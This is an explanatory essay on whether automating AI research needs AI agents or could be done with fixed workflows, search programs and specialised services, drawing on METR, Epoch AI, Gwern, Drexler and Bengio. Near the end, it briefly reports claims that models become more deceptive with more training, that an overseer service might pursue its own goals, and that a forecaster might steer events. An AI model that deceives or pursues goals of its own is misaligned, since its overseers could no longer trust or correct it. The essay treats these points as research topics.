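# Does automated AI research require AI agents?

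## What an AI agent is, and what "required" can mean

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI. It ranges from a language model that writes one training script at a researcher's request to a system that designs, trains and tests its own successor with no person involved. AI companies now pursue it openly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its staff use AI, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The progress OpenAI describes there comes from AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps and choose each step based on the last result.

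Researchers disagree about whether automated AI research requires agents or whether agents are just the approach companies happen to be taking. Many think AI systems will build better AI systems only once they can act as agents. Others think specialised tools and fixed programs could do the work, without a model choosing its own next step. Still others think the real limit is the model itself and expect little from better software around it. The dispute is partly about facts, but a fair amount of it comes from people using "agent" and "required" in different senses, so both words need to be defined before any evidence can help answer the question.

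### One experiment, four arrangements

Testing a new learning rate schedule is an example of a small research task. The learning rate is the size of the adjustment that a training program makes to a model at each step, and a schedule is a rule for changing that size during training. The researcher wants to know whether the new schedule trains a small language model to a given level of error in fewer steps than the usual one. A sound test needs working code, training runs under both schedules, and repeats from different random starting points ("seeds"), because results differ a little even between runs of the same schedule.

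The simplest arrangement uses a single-turn model, which receives one prompt and returns one answer. The researcher describes the schedule, the model writes the code, and the researcher runs it. If the error shoots up after 200 steps, a common sign that the learning rate is too high, only the researcher sees it. The researcher then decides whether to lower the rate, look for a bug or drop the idea, and writes a new prompt if needed.

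A programmer can automate the experiment, with no researcher at the keyboard, by writing a fixed workflow, which is a sequence of model calls whose order is set in advance. One call writes the schedule code. A script then trains the small model under the old and new schedules, with three seeds each. Another call reads the logs, and a last one drafts a paragraph of results. If the error rises sharply at step 200, the workflow still continues and drafts a paragraph about a failed run, unless the programmer foresaw the failure and wrote a branch for it.

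A search program copes better with bad results. It is ordinary code that asks a model, or a random process, for many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Here it might request 200 variants of the schedule, train a small model with each, and count the steps that each needs to reach the target error. The part that does the counting is an automatic scorer, a program that measures how good a candidate is without human judgement. The search program puts the ten best variants into its next prompt, requests 200 more, and repeats until the budget runs out. A schedule that wrecks the training run scores badly and drops out, and nobody has to diagnose it. So results do shape what happens next, but through a selection rule that a programmer wrote. The model has no way to question the scorer or to ask for extra seeds when two variants are close. (Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a borderline case: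 the company calls it a coding agent, though an evolutionary program around the model does the selecting.)

An agent receives a goal, such as testing a new learning rate schedule against an old one, and tools for editing files, running commands, starting training jobs and reading logs. The model edits the code and starts a short run. The error rises sharply, so the model reads the log, lowers the learning rate and tries again, and training is stable. It then finds that the old schedule's reference result came from a different batch size, so it reruns that baseline. The new schedule does better, but by less than the difference between seeds, so the model runs five more seeds before it writes a report. The model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, rather than following a sequence set by a programmer.

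Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They tell an agent from a workflow or a prompt by its loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

The definition is harder to apply if the researcher with the single-turn model pastes every error message back in and does whatever the model proposes, thirty times over. The researcher is then doing by hand what an agent's software does, and the model is effectively choosing the steps. The definition depends much more on who chooses the steps than on who carries them out.

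### The scaffold

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. Many people call it a harness, but Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory added to it. Here "scaffold" means all of this software.

A language model takes in text and produces text. To start a training job, the model in the example writes a line in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the line as a command, runs it on a computer and returns the log as more text. Such commands are the agent's tools. The loop calls the model again with the new log attached, until the model's output marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The logs of forty training runs will not fit, so the scaffold has to cut or summarise the older ones, which is called context management. Memory is what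 the scaffold stores outside the model's view for later use, such as a note that the baseline needed rerunning.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the interface between model and scaffold as a bottleneck. The scaffold holds the stopping rules, retry rules, permissions and memory format, and these reach the model only when the scaffold writes them into the prompt. Small changes to that text can greatly alter the same model's behaviour. A poorly designed scaffold can also hide some of the model's ability, and a minor fix then brings a large, unexpected gain. The paper calls this hidden ability a capability overhang.

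A competent agent needs a capable model as well as scaffolding. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of current agents to training inside the AI companies, where reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved the models' planning and tool use. When an agent succeeds or fails at research, it therefore takes further work to tell whether the model or the scaffolding was responsible.

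A reasoning model produces a long stretch of working before it answers, but it is still a single-turn model if it cannot act. It might write twenty pages on the learning-rate question, including the possibility that the new schedule could be unstable, and revise its code before answering. That can improve the code a lot, but the twenty pages contain predictions about the experiment but no results, because nothing has run. If the developer lets the model run code partway through its working and read the output, it has a loop and tools, and it counts as an agent.

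### What AI research consists of

The learning-rate test is a fragment of AI research. For the whole, the most detailed public list is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks. Epoch AI's version breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks under six phases, which OpenAI, in applying the list to its own agents, glosses as follows:

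- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

In the example, somebody had already decided to work on schedules and thought of a new one. The four arrangements differed in how the building, running and analysing were done, and even the agent started from that idea. The list also shows how much of research at a large company resembles operations work. "Run" includes keeping large clusters of processors healthy and catching problems during training runs. Success can also vary widely within a single phase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reported that agents working alone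 had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 35% at launching them.

Epoch AI rates each task by how far current AI automates it. It admits that these ratings are subjective judgements, but the scale is useful for defining "automated".

| Rating | Part played by AI in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Real help with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
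| 3 | Large pieces of the task under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The task from end to end, with little or no human involvement |

Automation of research varies in breadth as well as depth. At the narrow end, a person delegates one task, as in the learning-rate test. OpenAI's "research intern", a goal that the company says it reached in September 2026, is somewhat broader. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the broad end, a system carries out the whole research cycle. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention, which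 people in the field call recursive self-improvement. The article covers METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside review of the company that makes the Claude models, and reports that human researchers there remain in control of the process.

A system can easily have depth without breadth. Once someone has written the scorer, the search program in the example can earn a 5 for finding a good schedule while contributing nothing to the choice of what to study. A claim that agents are required is therefore incomplete without the tasks and the rating it applies to.

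A list of human research tasks also favours agents from the start, because an agent is more or less a system that takes on human tasks in roughly the human order. Epoch AI notes that future systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble current human research, and such a list would miss those routes.

### The 50% time horizon

The best-known measure of how much agents can do is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent may finish a "four-hour" task in minutes. Researchers use the measure mainly for long-horizon tasks, which require many dependent steps.

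Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, collects the times that people needed, and fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

Here a reflects the model's general level, and b reflects how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when a = b·ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The same curve gives a shorter 80% horizon, e^((a − 1.39)/b). METR ran most models in the series in one scaffold of its own, so a horizon describes a model in that scaffold and might differ in another.

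In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The strongest models soon neared the limit of what those tasks could measure, and in May METR cautioned on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

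A work week is about 40 hours, well past the length at which METR stopped trusting its older tasks. The update added longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, so "about a week" is only an order-of-magnitude figure. The values were uncertain even before the update. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, and that it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The growth rate of the horizons is better established than their values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

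The meaning of this pace is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In this fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Extending AI time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

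The time horizon is also weighted towards work that a program can check, which in Epoch AI's terms is building and running more than deciding and designing. METR's November update tried some tasks of the second kind. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark misrepresents research work altogether. He calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on in-house tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He puts the gap between METR's figures and these at more than thirtyfold. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist may need as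 little as a tenth of the time, but that would not account for all of it.

### Strict, practical and bottleneck claims

All sides accept that something must run experiments and use their results. AI researchers told Epoch AI in interviews that their work involves a feedback loop of hypothesis, experiments and results. Each of the four arrangements has some way of using results to choose what to try next. With the single-turn model a person chooses, and in the search program a selection rule does. It is an open question whether a model has to make that choice.

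"Agents are required" can mean at least three things. The strict claim is that no system can automate AI research unless a model chooses and carries out many steps itself. The practical claim is that other routes are possible, but agents get there sooner or at lower cost. The bottleneck claim is that the scaffold, not the model, now holds automation back. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, someone who thinks agents are indispensable but today's models are too weak to drive them would accept the strict claim and reject the bottleneck claim. An engineer who thinks better scaffolds would bring quick gains need not believe that agents are the only route.

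The strict claim rules out automated research without agents, so one clear counterexample would refute it, but no number of successful agents could prove it. The counterexample has to match the degree of automation at issue. A search program that finds a better learning-rate schedule refutes the strict claim for that task, but not for the whole research cycle. Support for the strict claim has to come from fair attempts at the alternatives that failed and from reasons why the alternatives must eventually fail, for instance that nobody can write an automatic scorer for the choice of a research direction. The claim also depends on how "agent" is defined. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and rule-based automation also have agentic loops. If any program that responds to feedback is an agent, the search program is one too, and the strict claim becomes uninteresting because it is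 true almost by definition.

The cleanest test of the practical claim would be to give a fixed workflow, a search program and an agent the same model, computing budget and research task, then compare what each produced and how long it took. How widely companies use agents is weaker evidence. Companies also train their models for agent work, so agents may be ahead partly because more money has gone into them.

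A natural way to test the bottleneck claim is to change either the model or the scaffold and keep the other fixed. Large gains from giving the same model a better scaffold would support the claim, while large gains from putting newer models in the same scaffold would count against it. METR's series, in which most models use a single scaffold, already offers some evidence of the second kind. Neither test fully separates the model's effect from the scaffold's, because a developer may have trained a model with a particular scaffold in mind.

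Agents can fail at research and still be required for automating it. To say that they are required is to say only that research will not be automated without them, just as a plane may need an engine and still not fly with the one it has. If the agent in the example mistakes noise between seeds for a real improvement, its failure shows that this model in this scaffold was not enough for the job. It does not show whether a fixed workflow would have done any better, and a workflow might well have written up the same noise. Repeated failure does weaken the practical claim, since an agent that spends a month's computing budget on unusable results is inefficient, but how much it does so depends on what other arrangements would have produced with the same budget.

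## The case that automated AI research needs agents

Much of the case for agents is older than the language models that now run as agents. Gwern Branwen made it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had argued that advanced AI could work as a "tool" and would be far safer that way. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but the tool only displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, and a person decides whether to act on it. Gwern replied that tools would lose to agents because agents both act better and learn better.

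Gwern uses "agent" broadly to mean any system that chooses its actions, which can include choosing what data to learn from or how long to compute. A language model in a loop with tools is one example.

### Acting better and learning better

The argument for having AI systems act is economic. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, so a system that drives them there is worth more to them than one that gives good advice. A system that acts also saves the time a person would take. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the trading algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast. As the algorithm gets better, the firm gains more by replacing the overseer, even if the replacement is worse in some respects.

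Chess went through this change in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow such a change, but he expects the pressure to remain. The parallel with research is loose, though. Chess players could see when the human had become a liability because every game has an undisputed result, but a research group can go a long time without learning whether its director's judgement helped.

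The argument about learning is less obvious and bears more directly on AI research. Data points differ in how much a system can learn from them, and so do experiments. A system that picks the informative ones will learn more from the same budget than one that takes whatever it receives. Gwern finds choices of this kind at every level of machine learning:

| Where the choice arises | What the system chooses | What typically makes the choice |
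|---|---|---|
| Within one computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing | Trained parts of the network |
| Training | Which examples to use next, how large each adjustment should be | A sampling rule, a schedule or a second network |
| Data collection | Which new examples to request | A rule that favours uncertain cases |
| Design | Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the network's architecture | A search program or a trained network |
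| The outside world | Which experiment to run or which option to try | An adaptive trial design or a system trained by reinforcement learning |

The gains can be very large. Gwern cites a toy problem in which choosing the data cuts the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose that training becomes unstable above some learning rate between 0 and 1, and a program has to locate that cutoff to within 0.001. Testing random points takes on the order of 1,000 training runs. If the program always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, each run halves that range, so ten runs are enough (2^10 is 1,024). Gains in real research are usually smaller. Gwern gives 50% or more for trials that shift their measurements towards whatever proves hard to estimate, compared with trials that divide them evenly.

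Sometimes a system cannot get the data it needs without acting. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a dataset of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. The arm has to try the movement it predicts is most likely to work, learn from the result and try a better one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games and then played against itself. Gwern credits self-play with raising AlphaGo from professional to superhuman level, because those games reached positions that no human game contained.

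Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can decline to act and simply answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough future to benefit from exploring. But the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, which may not be the ones a company can afford to build. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but he expects their advantage to grow as hardware and datasets do.

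### Each result decides the next test

AI research depends heavily on experiment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the study of deep learning "largely an experimental science" in *An Alien Mind*. He counts even the company's largest training runs as experiments, and says their results sometimes surprise it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes research as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. The company describes the daily work as largely a chain of these decisions about what to do next.

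If that is right, a single-turn model cannot carry out a research project, however capable it is, because it has to finish its answer before the first result exists. It could try to plan for every possible result. Suppose a project runs 20 experiments in a row, and each can end in one of three ways: the change helps, it hurts, or the run crashes. There are 3^20 possible histories, or about 3.5 billion. General rules such as "if the error shoots up, halve the learning rate" would merge most of these branches, so the number overstates the difficulty. The bigger problem is that a plan can only cover results that somebody foresaw.

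Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave its model Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days. Without running any tests, Claude could only have guessed which flag was responsible. A simple script could also have found the flag by switching the settings one by one, but somebody would first have had to suspect the settings.

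The strength of this argument depends on how unpredictable experiments are. If a model could reliably predict the outcome of a training run, it would not need to carry it out, and it could cover more of a project in one long answer. Such reliable prediction seems distant. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how trained models generalise to new situations, and he doubts that it can develop one soon without more powerful AI.

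### What a person in the loop costs

A researcher could get round the problem by keeping a single-turn model and feeding each result back to it by hand. The objection to this is delay, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives its size. Let f be the share of a project's original time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole project then goes faster by

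speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose that AI does its share ten times as fast as people did, so s = 10. If it handles 80% of the work, the project speeds up by 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times. If it handles 95%, the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 6.9. These inputs are illustrative, as are the others in this table:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit, however fast the AI |
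|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

With 80% of the work automated, going from AI that is ten times as fast as people to AI that is a hundred times as fast only raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Automating 95% of the work instead nearly doubles the speed-up when the AI is ten times as fast as people, and more than triples it when the AI is a hundred times as fast. So the better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by taking people out of the remaining steps, which is Gwern's point about the trading firm.

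Suppose a research project has 200 steps, and a person spends two minutes on each one reading the output and pasting it into the next prompt. This relaying takes six hours and 40 minutes in total. If the model and the computer need one minute per step, the project takes ten hours with the relaying and three hours and 20 minutes without it.

If each step is instead a one-hour training run, the runs take 200 hours and the relay adds only about 3%, provided that somebody is always there to do it. But someone who works eight hours a day gets through about eight steps a day, so the project takes 25 working days, while an unattended system running around the clock would finish it in a little over eight days. For slow experiments, most of the delay comes from the hours when nobody is at the keyboard. A person could relay results for several projects at once and lose less output overall, but each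 project would still wait overnight.

Removing the relay still leaves some delays. Anthropic found that human review of its code became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it names computing power as another limit. Time spent waiting for processors belongs to the 1 − f in the formula, because a training run takes just as long no matter who chooses the experiments.

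### What the developers plan

The companies have built this view into their plans. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Fortune (2026) says the system would also choose what to investigate, and people would supervise its experiments less closely. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, Pachocki distinguishes the research intern from the automated researcher by how specific the system's instructions have to be and how long it can work autonomously, the second of which is almost by definition a measure of an agent.

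The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, which draws on Pachocki's interview with MIT Technology Review, describes the planned system as a group of agents that work together and can tackle complex problems on their own. Pachocki expects something like "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals. He was more cautious about the models he had at the time. They could do in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week to code, but he would not let them design a complex system on their own. OpenAI's announced target therefore looks closer to a 4 than a 5 on Epoch AI's scale of automation. OpenAI added in its November update that its reports on research acceleration should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

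Anthropic presents its history as a steady move from chatbots to agents. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors, as in the relay of the previous example. Coding agents then began to write and edit files directly, and agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage of the timeline, dated "20XX?", agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic says this outcome is not inevitable. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, estimates in *Import AI 455* that there is a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

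Anthropic's history contains some evidence for the practical claim. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The timing fits the idea that agency caused the increase. But the models also improved a great deal over the same period, and Anthropic admits that lines of code measure quantity better than quality.

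Other companies appear to have similar plans. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, says every frontier AI company has a public milestone of creating agents that build their own successors. These plans show where the money is going and are decent evidence that well-informed people expect agents to be the quickest route, but they are poor evidence that other routes would fail. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents, and neither OpenAI's September report nor *When AI builds itself* compares agents with a search program or fixed workflow given the same resources. The term "agent" is also used loosely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* includes AlphaEvolve, a borderline case at best, in its account of the race to build tool-using agents.

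### Feedback without an agent

Research needs feedback, and people supply it slowly, but that doesn't mean a model has to direct the steps. The rule that found the unstable learning rate in ten runs, "test the midpoint", fits on one line of code. Another of Gwern's examples, the multi-armed bandit, is a program that divides its trials among several options while it learns which is best. One common version scores each option by its average result so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and always tries the option with the highest score. The program adapts to every result, even though a programmer wrote the whole rule in advance.

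Such programs are agents only in Gwern's broad sense, so they are evidence against the strict claim for the tasks they can do. Gwern quotes a 2019 forecast by the AI researcher François Chollet that within ten years automated search would replace the hand-made tricks of deep learning. That would automate a large piece of AI research without a language model making any decisions. The argument from delay has the same gap, because search programs can also run overnight without people.

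The strict claim also requires that some choices in research can't be made by any rule written in advance. Gwern quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that nobody could feasibly write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, partly because some of the tasks would change before the software was ready. AI research seems to have many tasks of this sort. In the learning-rate test, the agent found that the old schedule's reference result came from a different batch size. A program that only searches over schedules can't conclude that the baseline is wrong, because every option it considers is a schedule. A programmer can add a check for batch size after somebody thinks of it, but the next unexpected problem will probably be a different one.

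Given that premise, fully automated research needs agents almost by definition. Suppose a programmer keeps a fixed workflow but adds a call that shows the model the latest result and asks what to do next. If the workflow then does what the model proposes, the model is choosing the steps and the workflow has become an agent. If a person decides instead, the research is not fully automated. The strict claim might not hold in every case, because it requires the model to choose many steps. A company could conceivably let search programs run for weeks at a time and use a model only to pick the next search. Whether that would refute the strict claim depends on whether a model that chooses so rarely counts as an agent.

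The strict claim therefore depends on the argument from experiment and the premise about rules. It is much more plausible for the whole research cycle than for a task that has an automatic scorer. The other arguments support only the practical claim. A patient or wealthy developer could do without the savings in data and time. Gwern's trivial proof shows that a good enough agent will do at least as well as a tool, but the tool might still be good enough to automate the research. Eric Drexler disputes even the practical claim, arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency.

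## The case that tools, services and fixed programs could do it

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the most detailed version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a few years before chatbots came into wide use. He argued that AI systems could take over all of AI research without any self-improving agent among them, and called the result "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

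Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that produces a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time. Translation software is a service, and so is a program that searches for good network architectures. An agent that tests one learning-rate schedule and then stops would also count. Drexler opposes a much more specific kind of agent, which he calls an "AGI agent" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He means a single, opaque system that modifies itself and pursues broad goals in the world. Much of his report therefore doesn't apply to the agents that companies now use. The part that bears on the strict claim is chapter 10, where he describes agents in AI research as "useful products, not necessary components".

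### AI development as a set of tasks

Drexler observes that AI research consists of many technical tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, and none requires a system that can do everything. A developer typically combines existing components and training methods, trains the result against some measure of performance and revises it. Specialised tools can take over any of these steps while people do the rest.

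He argues that this leads to full automation because advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do.

Drexler presents the opening premise, that AI will match people at everything, as a hypothesis, which sceptics can reject. But even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that specialised services will do the automating. Deciding which experiment to run next is also a human task, and the system that automates it might be an agent. The case against agents therefore depends on the claim that the tasks, including this one, can be separated.

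Drexler's examples from 2017 were encouraging but narrow. Researchers had used automated search to set hyperparameters, discover rules for updating a network during training, and design parts of the network, but in each case people had defined the search space. Drexler expected new search spaces, and fundamental innovations generally, to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

### Improvement without a self

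Drexler's services improve one another. Suppose a service for finding training algorithms halves the cost of a training run. The architecture service can then test twice as many networks on the same budget, and it finds one that is unusually good at writing fast code for processors. A code-writing service built on that network speeds up the training software, so the next search for training algorithms costs less. People or other programs have replaced each service with a better version, without any program rewriting itself.

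Drexler thinks automating AI research with separate services is the most direct route to very rapid progress in AI. He argues that a self-improving agent would have to do fully automated AI research internally, so putting it all in one system only hides the difficulty. He also expects developers to have useful services first, because a system that could improve itself would have weaker predecessors that could already do some AI development. Developers would use those in ordinary research. They would gain little by later moving the whole process into one opaque system, and they would lose the chance to test the parts separately.

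This is a good argument against treating self-improvement as a shortcut, but it is much weaker against current agents, because companies don't have to seal anything inside them. An agent can write code for the next model, leave logs that engineers read, and then be replaced by that model. This is close to the distributed improvement Drexler described, except that agents do some of the work.

### What Drexler has kept and changed

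In a more recent essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler says that this process has already begun. One of his examples is automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter, and researchers once had to derive them by hand for every family of models. Theano, an early software library, and its successors automated this work, which let many more people try new designs. Drexler also points to hyperparameter search, where methods that choose their trials intelligently often need a tenth of the compute of a simple grid search, or less. He expects that removing any single bottleneck will have little effect, but that removing all of them would be revolutionary.

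Drexler still describes improvement as spread over many tools, with people carrying gains from one to another, but his account of the tools has changed more. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reassessment written more than four years after the report, criticizes him for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. In the new essay, Drexler grants that language models bring "a more integrated kind of generality" to human-like roles. They can interpret a request, propose a solution, use tools and judge the results.

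A language model that does all of this in a loop is an agent in the ordinary sense. Drexler's current position is therefore compatible with agents doing much of AI research, as long as they remain parts of an open system that people steer. He argues that it doesn't matter how general any one tool is, because coordinating the tools "is itself a task".

Readers disagree about how well the 2019 forecast has held up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. A reader commenting on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that AI has instead been moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. These views partly concern different things, since a company can train one general model and run it as thousands of short-lived processes, each with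 a small job. Drexler was largely wrong about specialised models, but a fixed workflow might still be able to call one general model for every task.

### Prediction as the source of ability

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different reason to doubt that agency matters so much. Replying to Gwern's essay on tools and agents, he says he thinks it is hard to find a better way of turning computation into intelligence than training a very large model to predict fixed data. He gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. He says 99.9% of the computation went into the predictor, and a light "adapter" then made it a useful chatbot. He still accepts that agents will be useful and that people need not stay in every loop.

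If Barak is right, most of the intellectual work in AI research could come from a model that never acts during its main training. But research may still need the adapter, because a small share of the computation may make the difference between a model that can describe an experiment and one that can carry it through. Barak's figure also predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train agents. Something also has to decide what to ask the predictor next, however good its predictions are.

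In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would only predict and explain. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain observed data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both work with explicit probabilities, so the system should be able to report how uncertain its answers are. They argue that such a system could generate hypotheses and design good experiments without having goals of its own.

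Statisticians have a standard way to turn predictions into a choice of experiment. Suppose that a training run fails and the system gives equal odds to two explanations, a learning rate that was too high and a corrupted data file. If the learning rate is to blame, a rerun at a lower rate has a 90% chance of success. If the file is to blame, the chance is 10%. A rerun with a new random seed has a 20% chance either way. The expected information from an experiment is

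information = H(result) − average H(result given the theory)

where H is uncertainty measured in bits. Before the lower-rate rerun, success and failure are equally likely, so H(result) is 1 bit. Once the theory is known, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits, so the rerun should yield about 0.53 bits. The new seed yields nothing, because both theories predict the same result. A few lines of code could make this choice.

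A world model has an advantage over an ordinary search program because its theories are open-ended. It might generate the theory that a surprising result comes from a mismatched batch size, as in the learning-rate test. This weakens the premise that no rule written in advance could cope with surprises, because the rule can stay fixed while the model supplies new theories for it to work on. Someone must still list the possible experiments, weigh their costs and decide which question is worth answering, and these are large parts of research.

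Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective would be fixed and independent of its interactions with the world, so training would not reward it for influencing events. Users could restrict it to counterfactual questions about what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. An election forecast can change an election, for example, and a system that made forecasts about the actual world might learn to make them come true. A separate copy of the system could check each answer and withhold any that seemed likely to influence the world in unacceptable ways.

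The training objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution and so make it safer. They cite evidence that current systems instead become more prone to deception with more training computation. The argument depends on whether a real network gets close enough to the ideal solution for its guarantees to matter.

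"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes three uses for a Scientist AI, which is designed not to be an agent: assisting human scientists, screening the actions of agents, and helping to build stronger AI. The paper describes developing superintelligence with the help of agents as particularly dangerous and recommends that researchers use a Scientist AI instead. Because people would use it as a research tool, the proposal supports the claim that AI research can be sped up greatly without agents. It gives less support to the claim that the whole research cycle could run without people. The paper also accepts that many of the tasks humans perform would require agency.

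### A network that chooses its own next task

One objection is that enough services, connected well enough, will amount to an agent. Richard Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that something has to combine the services when a new task comes up. An "overseer" that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans for as long as they took. It might then use the other services to pursue a goal of its own.

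Drexler replies that a system made of many parts does not behave like a single agent. The parts can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and a person can consult one without the others. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, and that services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Ngo guesses that Drexler would break up the overseer into bounded services too. The main disagreement would then be whether such a divided system could compete with a unified one.

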